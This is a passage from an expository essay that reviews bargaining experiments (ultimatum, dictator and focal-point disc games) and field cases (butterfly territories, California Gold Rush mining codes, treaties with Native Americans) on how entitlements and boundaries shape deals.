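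Hoffman and colleagues describe a larger effect in the version with both the game and the statement, reporting that only 4 of 22 pairs split equally and that controllers took $12.52 on average. This is hard to reconcile with the 32% that McAdams reports. If no controller could take more than $14, at most a quarter of them could have accepted $8 or less while averaging $12.52. Both accounts agree that controllers took much more when they had earned the role. Even $12.52 is below the $13 that Nash's solution predicts.

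Other results make it harder to conclude that people use a fallback only when they think they deserve it. Harrison and McKee chose their controllers by coin flip. When the surplus was $1, controllers divided the money altruistically in 9 of 15 cases, but when it was $2, they did so in only 1 of 9. In another version, students first practised under a rule that required both to agree and gave them a random payoff or nothing if they didn't. When some of them later became sole controllers, 13 of 17 bargains gave the controller at least what he could have taken alone. Practice may have taught them what sole control was worth, or made it seem more like a right. The groups were small, and an extra dollar is a weak test of how people behave when the stakes are high.

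According to Hoffman and colleagues, Burrows and Loomes also found that people behaved more selfishly when they had earned the right to, but still placed some value on fair outcomes.

### Earning the right to make an offer

Hoffman and colleagues wanted to know whether earning a role would have the same effect in two simpler games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, here $10, and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The most common offer is half, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

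A selfish proposer might still offer half out of caution. Suppose you are sure that the other person would accept $5, but think there is only an even chance that he would accept $2. Offering $5 leaves you with $5, while offering $2 leaves you with $8 half the time, or $4 on average. The dictator game removes this reason to offer half, because the other person has to take whatever the proposer gives.

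In some sessions, 12 students answered ten questions on current events. The six with the best scores became proposers and read in their instructions that they had earned the right. Some students also played a version with the same payoffs in which the proposer was a seller naming a price and the responder was a buyer.

When the experimenters assigned the roles arbitrarily and asked the students to divide $10, more than 85% of proposers offered at least $4. When the experimenters instead assigned the roles by quiz and called the game a sale, fewer than 45% did. Calling the game a sale lowered offers by itself, and adding the quiz to the sale version had a further effect small enough to be due to chance.

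The quiz had a clearer effect in the dictator game. When students who had earned the seller's role could set the price without the buyer's agreement, 4% left the buyer $4 and none left $5. In an earlier dictator experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, where nobody had earned a role, about 20% gave at least $4.

A model based only on disagreement payoffs can't explain why the quiz changed offers in the ultimatum game, because both students got nothing if they failed to agree, whoever had the higher score. An entitlement can therefore change what people propose without changing what they get if they disagree.

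Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that proposers took the word "earned" as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. They therefore ran a dictator game in which nobody earned anything and nobody, including the experimenter, could find out what any individual had done. They gave each dictator an unmarked envelope. Most held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, but a few held only 20 blank slips. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept ten pieces of paper and put the other ten back. Someone who later received ten blank slips couldn't know whether the envelope had ever held money.

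Two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing, and only 4 of 36 gave $3 or more. They kept about as much as people who had earned their role, or slightly more, so privacy could reduce giving about as much as an earned entitlement did. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because they care what others think of them, and less because they value fairness itself.

As an illustration, they quote the ethnologist Diamond Jenness, who found a year's earnings in fox skins hanging from poles beside empty cabins in the Arctic. Jenness thought the skins were safe because so few people lived there that everyone knew who was where, and a thief would probably be found out. The controllers in 1982 may have shared for a similar reason, since their partners were sitting in front of them. A stronger party that nobody could observe, or that did not need anyone's good opinion, would lack this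 reason for restraint.

### Earning the money itself

Students in those dictator games earned their role, but the money still came from the experimenter. In a 2002 study by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, dictators divided money they had earned themselves, and most gave nothing.

By itself, this could simply mean that people are less generous with money they have worked for. But in dictator games where the receiver had earned the money, many dictators gave the receiver more than half. They acted like someone who could empty a neighbour's barn without resistance but leaves most of the harvest to the neighbour who grew it. The relative power of the two parties is the same in both kinds of game, and only who earned the money differs.

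This favours a version of respect for boundaries based on earned claims over one based on possession. Hume thought people would naturally let everyone keep what they held. In these games the dictator holds the money, but the receiver has a better claim to it, and many people respect that claim. Ben might therefore be more willing to respect a fence around vegetables that Ann has grown than one around wild banana trees that she happened to reach first.

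### Claims that the money can't cover

A claim can influence bargaining even after it has become impossible to satisfy. Suppose a customer promises Ann 60 and Ben 40 for a job, then goes bankrupt with only 80 left. Ann and Ben get nothing unless they agree on how to divide the 80. Since their fallbacks are equal, the Nash solution gives them 40 each, which leaves Ann to bear the whole loss of 20. Dividing the money in proportion to their claims would give Ann 48 and Ben 32, and sharing the loss equally would give Ann 50 and Ben 30. The broken promise is their only reason to prefer either of these divisions to 40 each.

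Gächter and Riedl (2003) studied this kind of problem in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*. They found that such claims strongly affected the opening offers, how long the parties bargained, how much each conceded and whether they reached a deal. They call a claim of this kind a "moral property right", which influences bargainers independently of their legal rights.

So the disagreement point people argue from is partly a moral judgment about what each of them ought to have. If Ben raided Ann's farm and then offered her a deal, her actual fallback would be what he had left her, but she might still bargain as if the stolen goods were hers. This resembles Gauthier's argument against willingly keeping a bargain that starts from theft. Bargaining this way may get Ann a better deal, but it may also leave her with none, since Gächter and Riedl found that claims affect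 disagreements too.

Stewart Schwab's 1988 experiment, which McAdams describes, produced a similar effect with a legal rule. Students negotiated a labour contract for a union or a company. Some learned that the company could move work to a non-union plant unless the contract forbade it, and others that it couldn't unless the contract allowed it. Such a rule only fills a gap in a signed contract, so in theory it shouldn't affect how the parties share the gains. But union negotiators got better contracts overall when the rule favoured them, and managers did worse. According to Schwab, each side acted "as if they must purchase the right" when the rule favoured the other.

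The controllers in the 1982 experiment had a fallback worth $12 and often ignored it, while Schwab's students made concessions to get around a rule they could have waived without giving anything up. McAdams points out that nobody told the controllers the law gave them their power, whereas Schwab's students knew the rule was a legal one. But the experiments differed in many other ways. Schwab's students, for instance, bargained over four issues at once, and for part of a grade instead of money.

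### How far the disagreement payoff moves the deal

Hoffman and Spitzer's coin flip gave one student almost everything and the other nothing, which may have made an even split unusually attractive. *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) measured the effect of smaller changes. Subjects bargained over a known sum with a series of different opponents. The experimenters drew new disagreement payoffs at random for each game, and both players knew them.

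Some games used a strict procedure that Nash devised, in which each player names a demand without seeing the other's. If the two demands add up to no more than the available sum, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they get their disagreement payoffs. In other games, players could bargain more freely.

Under both procedures, the results moved in the direction theory predicts, but only about half as far. If a person's disagreement payoff rises by 10, an even split of the surplus should give that person 5 more. In the experiment, that person received roughly 2.5 more. Anbarci and Feltovich report that the pattern appeared in early and late rounds and held when the stakes changed moderately, so inexperience probably doesn't explain it.

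Applied to Ann and Ben, this would bring every deal closer to 50–50.

| No-deal payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Even split of the surplus | Half the predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 10, 30 | 40, 60 | 45, 55 |

If Ben's raid becomes the expected outcome when bargaining fails, Ann loses 10 instead of 20. A fence would still improve her terms, but by less than bargaining theory predicts.

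Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models of self-interest can't explain why bargaining outcomes respond so weakly to changes in disagreement payoffs, even if people dislike risk, but that a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs can. In later work, they examined focal points, such as an even split, as another possible explanation.

Their disagreement payoffs were random, so nobody had earned them. In Hoffman and Spitzer's experiment, Nash's solution predicts that a controller will get $13, which is $6 more than an even split. Controllers chosen by coin flip who accepted $7 got none of that $6. If the disputed average of $12.52 is right, controllers who had earned their role got about nine-tenths of it. The two experiments are too different to combine into a single estimate, but they suggest that a disagreement payoff's effect on the bargain may depend a great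 deal on how the bargainer got it.

In a dispute that might go to court, the disagreement point is what each side expects from a trial. In an experiment that McAdams describes, Coursey and Stanley had pairs divide 100 tokens, with a random draw standing in for the trial if they failed to agree. They compared a rule under which each side pays its own costs with one under which the loser pays both sides' costs. The loser-pays rule makes a trial worse for a plaintiff who will probably lose, and settlements under it were more favourable to the defendant only when the plaintiff had less than an even chance of winning. The bargainers therefore took account of what would happen if talks failed, even though that was uncertain.

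A high disagreement payoff may be a disadvantage in group bargaining. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) analyses groups whose talks may break down after any failed round, leaving each member with a fixed disagreement payoff. Members with higher disagreement payoffs get more if everyone has to agree. If a majority short of unanimity can decide, a higher disagreement payoff either reduces what a member can expect to get or helps only up to a point.

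This happens because a proposer who needs only some of the votes will seek them from the people who will accept the least. Suppose Ann would get 30 without a deal and her two neighbours would get 10 each. If two votes are enough, the neighbours can agree with each other and leave her out. A rule of respect for boundaries would prevent them from disposing of her land this way by giving her a veto over anything that crossed her fence.

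### When both sides feel entitled

A moral judgment can settle a dispute only if both sides share it. Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately wrote down what they thought a judge would award and what they thought would be fair.

On average, the plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. The judge had awarded $30,560, so the gap in what seemed fair was more than half the award. This gap was a slightly better predictor of whether a pair would settle than the gap in their forecasts. Changing the cost of going to trial did not significantly change how often pairs settled.

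In a later experiment by the same researchers, 94% of pairs settled when students learned which side they were on only after reading the testimony, compared with 72% when they knew beforehand. The students who learned their side afterward had read the testimony from behind something like a veil of ignorance, and their views of what was fair did not differ by role.

If Ann and Ben agree on where the fence runs before either knows which side will contain the orchard, they may avoid a quarrel later. But if each grew up being told that the orchard belonged to their own family, more evidence might only strengthen both convictions. McAdams notes that the researchers drew a similar conclusion about lawsuits, where more information may make a settlement less likely.

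### Paying for consent

Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer (1987) let students bargain over whether one of them would have to taste a very bitter substance. As McAdams describes it, one option paid A $10 and B nothing. The other paid A $10 and B $20, but A had to hold an ounce of the substance in the mouth for 20 seconds. An earlier experiment had found that people would give up about $4 on average to avoid the taste, so both students could gain if B paid A enough to put up with it.

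When A was the controller, nothing bitter could enter A's mouth without A's consent, and 16 of 18 chose the bitter option. When B was the controller, A had no veto, and all 22 chose it. In this experiment, requiring A's consent hardly changed how often the bitter option was chosen, but it did change who had to pay whom.

McAdams doubts that neighbours would bargain so smoothly. A may have thought the experimenter, not B, was responsible for the taste. If a kennel owner threatened to fill your house with the smell of dogs, you might be too angry to offer him money. You might also never think of making an offer, whereas the experimenters brought people together, invited them to bargain and gave them a form to sign.

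The students could also rely on the experimenter to honour that form and to pay a controller's fallback in full. Neither student had to worry that the other would steal the $12 after the talks failed, a possibility that other experimenters have introduced on purpose. Most of these bargains involved less than $20, so they are weak evidence of how people behave when giving in would mean losing their land or their lives. Nearly all the subjects were students, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about what counts as earning something.

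Human feelings about fairness and about what others will think explain much of the gap between these results and Nash's solution. A bargainer without these feelings might have taken $13 after the first coin flip and given the receiver in the dictator game nothing, regardless of who had earned the money.

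## Experiments on focal lines and on property without enforcement

The experimenters in those studies decided in advance who held what. Other economists have offered pairs of people goods that belonged to nobody, left them with nothing if they failed to agree, and tested whether they divided the goods along a line both could see. Schelling had tried this with his problem of the two commanders and the river, but only informally and with 45 people.

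### Claiming the nearest disc

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, turned the idea into a game with real money. Two players see a nine-by-nine grid. Each player has a coloured base on one side, and discs worth money lie on the squares. Without communicating, each player chooses which discs to claim. Players earn the value of the discs they claim, but if both claim the same disc, neither earns anything.

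The simplest games had two discs. Suppose a disc worth 6 lies near Ann's base and one worth 5 lies near Ben's. They avoid a clash if each claims the disc nearer their own base, which Ann prefers, or if each claims the disc farther away, which Ben prefers. In control games, both discs lay halfway between the bases, so players could not use nearness to choose between them.

The results below come from *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review of this research by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020). Efficiency is the share of the available money that players would earn on average if paired at random.

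| Values of the two discs | Claimed the near disc (left player, right player) | Efficiency with one disc near each player | Efficiency with both discs halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 76%, 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 66%, 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 66%, 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Two players who each tossed a coin would earn half the money on average. Nearness helped a great deal when the discs were equal and a fair amount when they were worth 6 and 5. With 8 and 3, players did better than in the control game but hardly better than coin-tossers, and with 10 and 1 nearness made no significant difference. (The figures for that last game don't fit together, since players who claimed near discs at those rates should have avoided a clash about half the time.)

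The line weakens because the player on the poorer side has less to lose by crossing it. Let *L* be the value of the disc near Ann, *S* the value of the one near Ben, and *q* the chance that Ann claims Ben's disc. Ben does better by claiming hers if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*S*, or *q* > *S*/(*L* + *S*).

With discs of 6 and 5, Ben should cross the line only if the other player is more than 45% likely to cross too. The threshold is 27% with 8 and 3, and 9% with 10 and 1. In the first game, fewer than a quarter of the players on each side claimed the far disc, so someone in Ben's position did best to respect the line. In the other two games, at least a third on each side did, so he would have earned more on average by claiming the larger disc.

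The researchers also tried games with four and eight discs, where nearness again raised efficiency substantially. In these games, players claimed the discs closest to the middle less often, as though leaving a margin on either side of a disputed border. Pairs who decided together followed the focal rule more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were not very different. That may matter for states and companies, which usually decide through committees.

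Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, found that players were again significantly more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones, but that players favoured by the layout sometimes turned down the advantage.

### A difference of ten cents

Other focal points have proved less robust. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of people to try to choose the same option from two labelled X and Y. When both options paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so randomly matched players would agree 64% of the time.

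They then changed the payoffs so that each player did better under a different option. With payoffs of $5.10 and $5, the share choosing X fell to 52%, and agreement fell to 38%. Agreement was 46% when the larger payoff was $6 and 47% when it was $10, so in all three games people would have agreed more often by tossing coins.

How the players failed to coordinate depended on the size of the payoff difference. When it was ten cents, the players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than the other players were. When it was $1 or $5, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

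Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with all the payoffs either divided by ten or tripled. Higher stakes led more people to choose the conspicuous label when the players' interests coincided, but not when they conflicted.

A line between two players might work better as a focal point than the letter X because it connects each good with a particular person. Isoni and colleagues later removed the bases from a version of their game in which players could communicate, and the positions of the discs then made almost no difference. But the line may not fully explain the difference in results, because the two sets of experiments also described the task differently. Crawford's subjects chose between ways of paying both players, while players at the table claimed objects for themselves.

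People might resist a focal point because they dislike earning less than the other person, or because they want a different outcome. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated these reasons in *The pizza night game*. A couple who want to eat together must each choose between two pizza restaurants without communicating. Both know that she will enjoy the meal more than he will at either restaurant, so he has no reason to prefer one. In the experimental version, players coordinated more often than in games where each preferred a different outcome, even when one would earn 17 and the other 4. Conflict of interest was the main obstacle, which is a problem for the claim that boundaries are focal among diverse agents.

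Strangers who know little about each other's aims may find it harder to settle on an obvious line, even though Ben can't object that a line favours Ann if he doesn't know that it does. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, tested games in which players knew only their own payoffs. This information could not help them coordinate, but it still influenced their choices, and nearness had only small effects on how often they succeeded.

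### Ninety seconds to agree

Schelling thought focal points would matter even when people could talk. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues tested this with 312 students in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014). Each pair had 90 seconds in which both players could see every claim, withdraw their own and accept the other's. If their claims still conflicted at the end, both got nothing.

Three layouts appeared in both rounds of sessions, which makes 156 pairings for each.

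| Value of the disc near each player | Both took the near disc | Both took the far disc | Both got nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 135 | 20 | 1 |
| £6 and £5 | 100 | 51 | 5 |
| £8 and £3 | 64 | 52 | 37 |

(In the last row, three pairings ended in other ways.)

When the discs had equal values, swapping sides was as profitable as staying put, and 20 pairings swapped. Swapping is the laboratory counterpart of the rule that intruders win, and it was much less popular than staying put. When the discs were worth £6 and £5, the player on the side with the more valuable disc got it about twice as often as the other player did. When they were worth £8 and £3, that player's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

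In these games, pairs agreed no more often, and earned no more in total, when each player had a disc nearby than when the discs lay halfway between them. The line affected who got the larger share, but players who could talk didn't need it to reach a deal.

Players also put equality ahead of the line. In one layout, the discs near one player were worth £2 and £1, and those near the other were worth £4 each. Keeping to their own sides would have given the players £3 and £8, but they could also divide the money £5 and £6. None of the 72 pairs kept to their own sides, and 68 of the 69 that reached a deal chose the more equal division. The player on the richer side got the £6 somewhat more often, so the line still influenced who received the larger share.

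Players also rarely gave up money to keep a clear dividing line. When each had a £5 disc nearby and a third lay in the middle, they could have taken one each and left the third, but only 9 of 84 pairs did so. Most pairs agreed that one player would take two discs and the other one.

If people treated Ann and Ben's fence in the same way, they would ignore it whenever a more equal division was possible. But nobody owned the discs before the game began, and a player who refused to agree got nothing, whereas Ann already owns what is behind her fence and can live on it if the talks fail. The table games are therefore better evidence of how people agree on a new boundary than of whether they respect an existing one.

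The timing of the agreements also fits poorly with Schelling's argument. He argued that bargaining with a deadline must reach a last moment when nobody can reply, so people will expect the focal outcome then and won't accept less beforehand. On this argument, nearness should matter most among pairs who hold out.

Isoni and colleagues found the reverse. They looked at 14 cases where keeping to one's own side would give the players unequal amounts. The player on the richer side earned significantly more in eight of these cases among pairs who agreed within a minute, but in only one among pairs who took longer.

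In one of the games, one £5 disc lay near one player and two lay near the other. After a minute, 57 of the 84 pairs still hadn't agreed. The player with one disc nearby was claiming £10 in 50 of these pairs, and the player with two was claiming £10 in 49, so most of these pairs were in a game of chicken.

The researchers suggest that some players follow the Bourgeois strategy from the Hawk–Dove game, holding out when the layout favours them and yielding when it doesn't, while others are tough or accommodating whatever the layout. A line can then settle a dispute quickly if the person it disadvantages was already inclined to give way, but it has little effect on two people who are both determined to win.

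### Holding something, and getting there first

Ownership usually involves more than being close to something. In an experiment by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, described in a review by Isoni and colleagues, the players already held part of what they were dividing. Each received four cards at random from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10 and any other combination was worthless, so if both players held aces, they had to combine their cards to earn anything. Each player then demanded an amount of money, and both got what they asked for if the demands totalled no more than £10.

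Among players who held two aces, 95% asked for £5. Among those with three aces, 52% still asked for £5, 24% asked for £6, and only 12% asked for £7.50, the share that matched their cards. A third of the players with one ace asked for only £2.50. Players with more aces did ask for more, but equal shares had a stronger influence on what people asked for, much as they did when a coin flip decided who controlled the money.

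Going first can also help a player get their preferred outcome, even when the other player can't see their choice. Russell Cooper and colleagues studied a game in which two people had to choose matching actions. One match paid 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and the other match reversed these amounts. When the players chose at the same time, they reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. When the first player chose earlier, they reached it 62% of the time, although the options and payoffs were the same and the second player couldn't see what the first had chosen.

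Players who claimed more early on had a similar advantage in bargaining. In games where every disc lay halfway between the bases, Isoni and colleagues compared the players' claims five seconds after the start. A player who had claimed £1 more than the other at that point ended up with 19p more on average. The effect was much weaker among pairs who took more than a minute to agree, because both players were usually claiming the same amount by then.

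### Arriving first when others can attack

Players at the table could block each other, but neither could take a disc by force. In DeScioli and Wilson's experiment, groups of ten people controlled figures in a virtual world, where they could gather food worth real money and fight each other for it. No authority assigned them territory.

Arriving first improved people's chances of winning only where the food grew in patches. A likely reason is that a patch is worth defending, while someone who meets a rival on an evenly stocked field loses little by moving on.

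This supports the argument about boundaries better than the disc games do, because the convention appeared where people had the most to fight over and could use violence to get it. First arrivals were more likely to win, but latecomers still won some of the contests. A rule of first arrival would also give Ben the fruit in Ann's orchard if he got there before her one morning.

### Habits from outside the laboratory

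The foragers may have invented their convention or brought it with them as a habit, like letting the first arrival keep a seat. Such a habit can't be the whole explanation, since people in the evenly stocked world presumably shared it and no convention appeared there. The need to avoid fights could have prompted people to apply a familiar rule, as Sugden's account of analogy would predict.

A convention that a group is inventing should grow stronger as its members gain experience, while one they already know should work from the start. In the table games with communication, each person played 18 games. The advantage of the richer side showed some sign of increasing in the first set of sessions but no trend in the second. Most of the players seem to have arrived with the idea that they could claim the things near them.

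People also have habits about who should give way. Håkan Holm told players in Sweden whether the other person was a man or a woman, in a game where each preferred a different outcome. Both men and women held out for the larger payoff more often against a woman. This helped mixed pairs to coordinate, though the woman tended to get the smaller payoff, and it made two women more likely to fail to coordinate. In a later American sample, only the women behaved this way. Holm's players knew the other person's real gender, so they may have been expressing an attitude towards women as well as trying to coordinate.

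Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing compared how players from India and the United States played the same game, in which two players had to choose the same one of three colours. One colour gave both players 30, and each of the others gave one player 50 and the other 20. When the experimenters made one of the unequal options conspicuous, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt. Americans responded more strongly than Indians when the equal option was made conspicuous.

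## Field evidence from animals, mining claims, treaties and borders

While the people in these experiments risked small sums, animals, miners and states have risked injury or death over boundaries. But it is harder to tell why they hold back when they do. If Ben stays off Ann's land, he may be respecting the boundary, or he may expect to lose a fight. The most useful cases are those where the two explanations predict different behavior, such as when both sides have a claim to the same place or the owner is clearly weaker.

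### Two owners of one sunspot

Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. The zoologist Nick Davies noticed that they chased other males out of these sunspots, and he studied this through observation and simple removal experiments. He looks back on the work in *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2018). Davies removed an owner, let another male settle in the sunspot, and then released the first. According to the University of Maryland lecture slides *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, the new owner always beat the former one.

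The study became a standard example of the Bourgeois strategy. Strength couldn't easily explain the result, because the male that lost had been defending the same sunspot shortly before. When Davies got two males to settle in one sunspot, so that each behaved as its owner, they fought much longer than usual.

Researchers in Sweden found instead that returning owners fought long battles and usually won. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, analysed films of males fighting over sunspots. The encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter later. The Maryland slides give two possible reasons why the English and Swedish results differ. The territories may not have been equally valuable, since a sunspot that soon disappears is hardly worth fighting over, or the males' fighting ability may have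 changed while they were away.

Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that speckled wood butterflies do not use ownership as an arbitrary way to settle contests. *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting*, a textbook note from Oxford University Press, says that biologists have now rejected the claim that the resident always wins.

Holding a sunspot seems to make a male fight harder, so owners may not win most contests only because the best fighters end up with the sunspots. A Bug Blog (2011) describes experiments by Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund in which time in a sunspot made a male more persistent, and therefore more likely to win, even if he had started as the subordinate of the two. Fights involving males with this experience were also more intense and lasted longer than fights in the control group.

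This looks more like the attachment to possessions in Gintis's model than like a coin toss, so intruders may leave without following any convention about ownership.

In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, John Krebs removed resident pairs of this woodland bird for short periods and released them after other pairs had moved in. The contests that followed were longer and more likely to involve physical fights than those between established neighbours or between residents and ordinary intruders. Replacement pairs were more likely to win the longer they had held the territory.

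This gradual change suggests that a pair's stake in the territory grows with time, perhaps because the pair learns its way around. A simple convention would not produce it. If birds deferred to the current pair, the replacements should have won from the start, and if they deferred to the first pair, the former residents should have won however long they had been away. Fights also became more severe as the replacements' stay lengthened and then less severe again, as one would expect if fights were hardest when both pairs had a similar amount to lose.

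In at least one report, animals follow something like the reverse rule, where intruders win. The Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* lives in groups, with each spider in its own hiding place. When a disturbed spider runs into an occupied one, the occupant reportedly doesn't attack but leaves to find another, and may displace a third spider. This could be a convention, or hiding places could be too easy to replace to be worth defending.

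In 2015, Tom Sherratt and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons reviewed the research on respect for property and found that few studies had shown owners winning by convention alone. Respect for ownership is common in animals, but most of it may depend on owners being stronger, more motivated or better informed. If so, Ann's fence would still help her, unless Ben was so strong that her determination made no difference.

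### Mining without a state

In January 1848, workers building a sawmill for the rancher John Sutter found gold in California. The economist John Umbeck treated the gold rush that followed as a test of how people assign property when no government does it. Umbeck (1977) reports in *The California Gold Rush* that the military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights in February without replacing them. The governor could not have enforced much anyway, because soldiers earned $7 a month and deserted for the mines. Their number fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 during 1848.

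Nearly every miner carried a gun in 1848, yet observers reported little violence. Umbeck argues that this was because gold-bearing land was still abundant. The known goldfields grew to more than 10,000 square miles within six months, so a miner who found a place crowded could move on more easily than he could fight. Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave an individual exclusive rights to a piece of land.

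Such agreements appeared in 1849, when tens of thousands of newcomers made land scarce. At one camp, two miners digging towards each other argued about where one man's ground ended, and friends of one of them called a meeting. Miners at such meetings voted on the size of a claim and what its holder had to do to keep it. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of their codes. Many required a miner to mark the corners of his claim and work it regularly, and in return the others would help him keep intruders off.

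Umbeck argued in a 1981 book that the miners' rules reproduced what they would have got by fighting, although the rules look like a boundary convention that emerged without a state. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) summarises the argument. A miner could spend his time digging or trying to take more land, and would stop expanding when the extra land was no longer worth the lost digging. The miners could foresee this, so they agreed on claims of that size without a fight. They required holders to keep working their claims so that enough men would always be nearby to defend everyone's.

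Majority voting fits this account. Umbeck reasoned that if miners were about equally good with guns, the larger group would win a fight, so a vote gave the same result without one.

He describes one district where the first miners had taken large claims along a river bar, but newcomers came to outnumber them. The newcomers called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to 40 feet, and the holders could not stop them. The miners then chose from the smaller claims in order of arrival until none remained.

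This is one of the few cases where the existing boundaries didn't match the balance of power, and the majority used its strength to move them. But it kept the rule that whoever came first should choose first, even though this left many of the newcomers with nothing.

Sutter's own claim was even weaker. He and his carpenter, James Marshall, asked miners for up to half of the gold they found near the mill, based on an agreement with local Indians that the governor had not recognised. Some miners paid. Sutter and Marshall later lowered their demand to a third, then dropped it in the summer of 1848 when a party from Oregon refused to pay.

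### Force, fairness or habit

McDowell describes several objections to the theory that claims followed force. The economists Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson pointed out in 2001 that Americans hardly fought each other over claims, and that the miners said the rules were meant to give everyone an equal chance and stop a few rich men from taking over the diggings. McDowell adds that once guns are involved, a miner can't compare what he would lose by fighting with the value of lost digging time, because he might die.

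In Umbeck's account, miners agreed on claims to avoid fighting, so the absence of fighting is consistent with it. The sizes of the claims don't show whether he is right. In the Kelsey district's code of 1856, a claim could be 150 feet by 60 on ground that others had already worked, but only 100 by 50 in a newly discovered ravine. Claims might have been smaller on fresh ground because miners would have fought harder over it. But people who wanted everyone to have a similar chance of finding gold would also have made claims smaller where the ground was richer.

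Zerbe and Anderson thought shared culture supplied focal points. The miners believed people were entitled to what they worked for, and they were used to settling things at democratic meetings. McDowell doubts that these values were specific enough, because the same people had thought it fair in the East for owners to leave land idle or buy as much as they liked. She thinks that customs developed in 1848, before anyone held a meeting, and that later miners used them as the starting point for their codes.

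The rules also protected miners less than the word "claim" suggests. McDowell compares a miner's hold on his ground to a café customer's hold on a chair. The miner could leave his tools to keep his place while he ran an errand, but if he stayed away too long, someone else could take it. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, found that "claim jumping", or taking over another miner's claim, became the most common way to acquire one. An earlier paper, *Order Without Law?*, found that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of holders, which left miners with chronic insecurity and litigation.

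Even so, Clay and Wright acknowledge that the codes controlled violence. Clear rules about when a boundary lapses can apparently keep the peace just as well as rules that make it permanent. Under the miners' rules, though, Ann would lose her orchard if she stopped picking the fruit.

American values can't be the whole explanation, because similar systems appear elsewhere. McDowell describes gold rushes in Brazil, Africa and Southeast Asia where people who knew nothing of California recognised temporary claims based on being there first and continuing to dig. This is some evidence that people in similar circumstances converge on similar boundaries without copying each other. However, they were all humans digging for surface gold with simple tools, so we can't infer much about agents that differ more widely.

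The restraint had limits. In California, Americans used force to expel miners from other ethnic groups. McDowell finds little violence in the modern gold rushes except between people of different tribes or ethnicities. The miners who respect each other's holes often dig them on somebody else's property, which the owners can't protect without armed guards around the clock. Miners respected the boundaries of people who could retaliate or whose help they wanted, but often ignored those of people who were outnumbered or whom they saw as outsiders.

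### Buying land and taking it

European settlers and Native Americans often disagreed about who owned the land. The settlers arrived with royal charters to large areas, but Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* points out that numerous tribes could credibly claim to control them. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) modelled the choice both sides then faced between fighting and negotiating.

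The American Conservative summarises the model. If fighting becomes easier, perhaps because one side gets better weapons, disputes should turn violent more often. If negotiating becomes easier, perhaps because a tribe has clear land rights that other tribes recognise, the parties should trade more often. A visible boundary therefore helps negotiation in this model, but it is only one of several influences.

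Historical counts of treaties and battles fit this account. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, far more treaties were signed than battles fought in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. Before the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The Mexican War then gave the United States a standing army, which could fight for them.

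However, the price in a treaty depends on what would happen if the sellers refused, so a treaty does not prove that the buyers respected the sellers' boundary. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the people living on it. The table shows the price if the two sides split the surplus from a sale evenly. Payoffs from war are averages, net of its costs.

| If nobody sells | Settlers' no-deal payoff | Residents' no-deal payoff | Price |
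|---|---|---|---|
| The settlers stay away | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| War with even odds, costing each side 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| War that the settlers have a 90% chance of winning, costing them 5 and the residents 20 | 85 | −14 | 0.5 |

All three sales would appear in the records as peaceful treaties. In the second, the residents accept less than the land is worth to them, and in the third they sell it for almost nothing.

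Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, looked for this effect in treaties between tribes and the United States, and concluded that the government had used its military superiority to reduce the prices it paid for land. Of the field evidence, this comes closest to the bargaining theory. Even when the two sides reached an agreement without violence, they did not bargain from a fallback in which each withdrew behind its own boundary.

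The same example shows that relative power alone doesn't explain the battles. In each row both sides prefer a sale to a war, so a growing imbalance should lead to worse treaties for the tribes, not to more battles. The two sides may have fought because they disagreed about who would win, or because the tribes expected the government to break its promises whatever price it paid. The people who chose war may also have gained from it in ways that the settlers' and residents' payoffs leave out.

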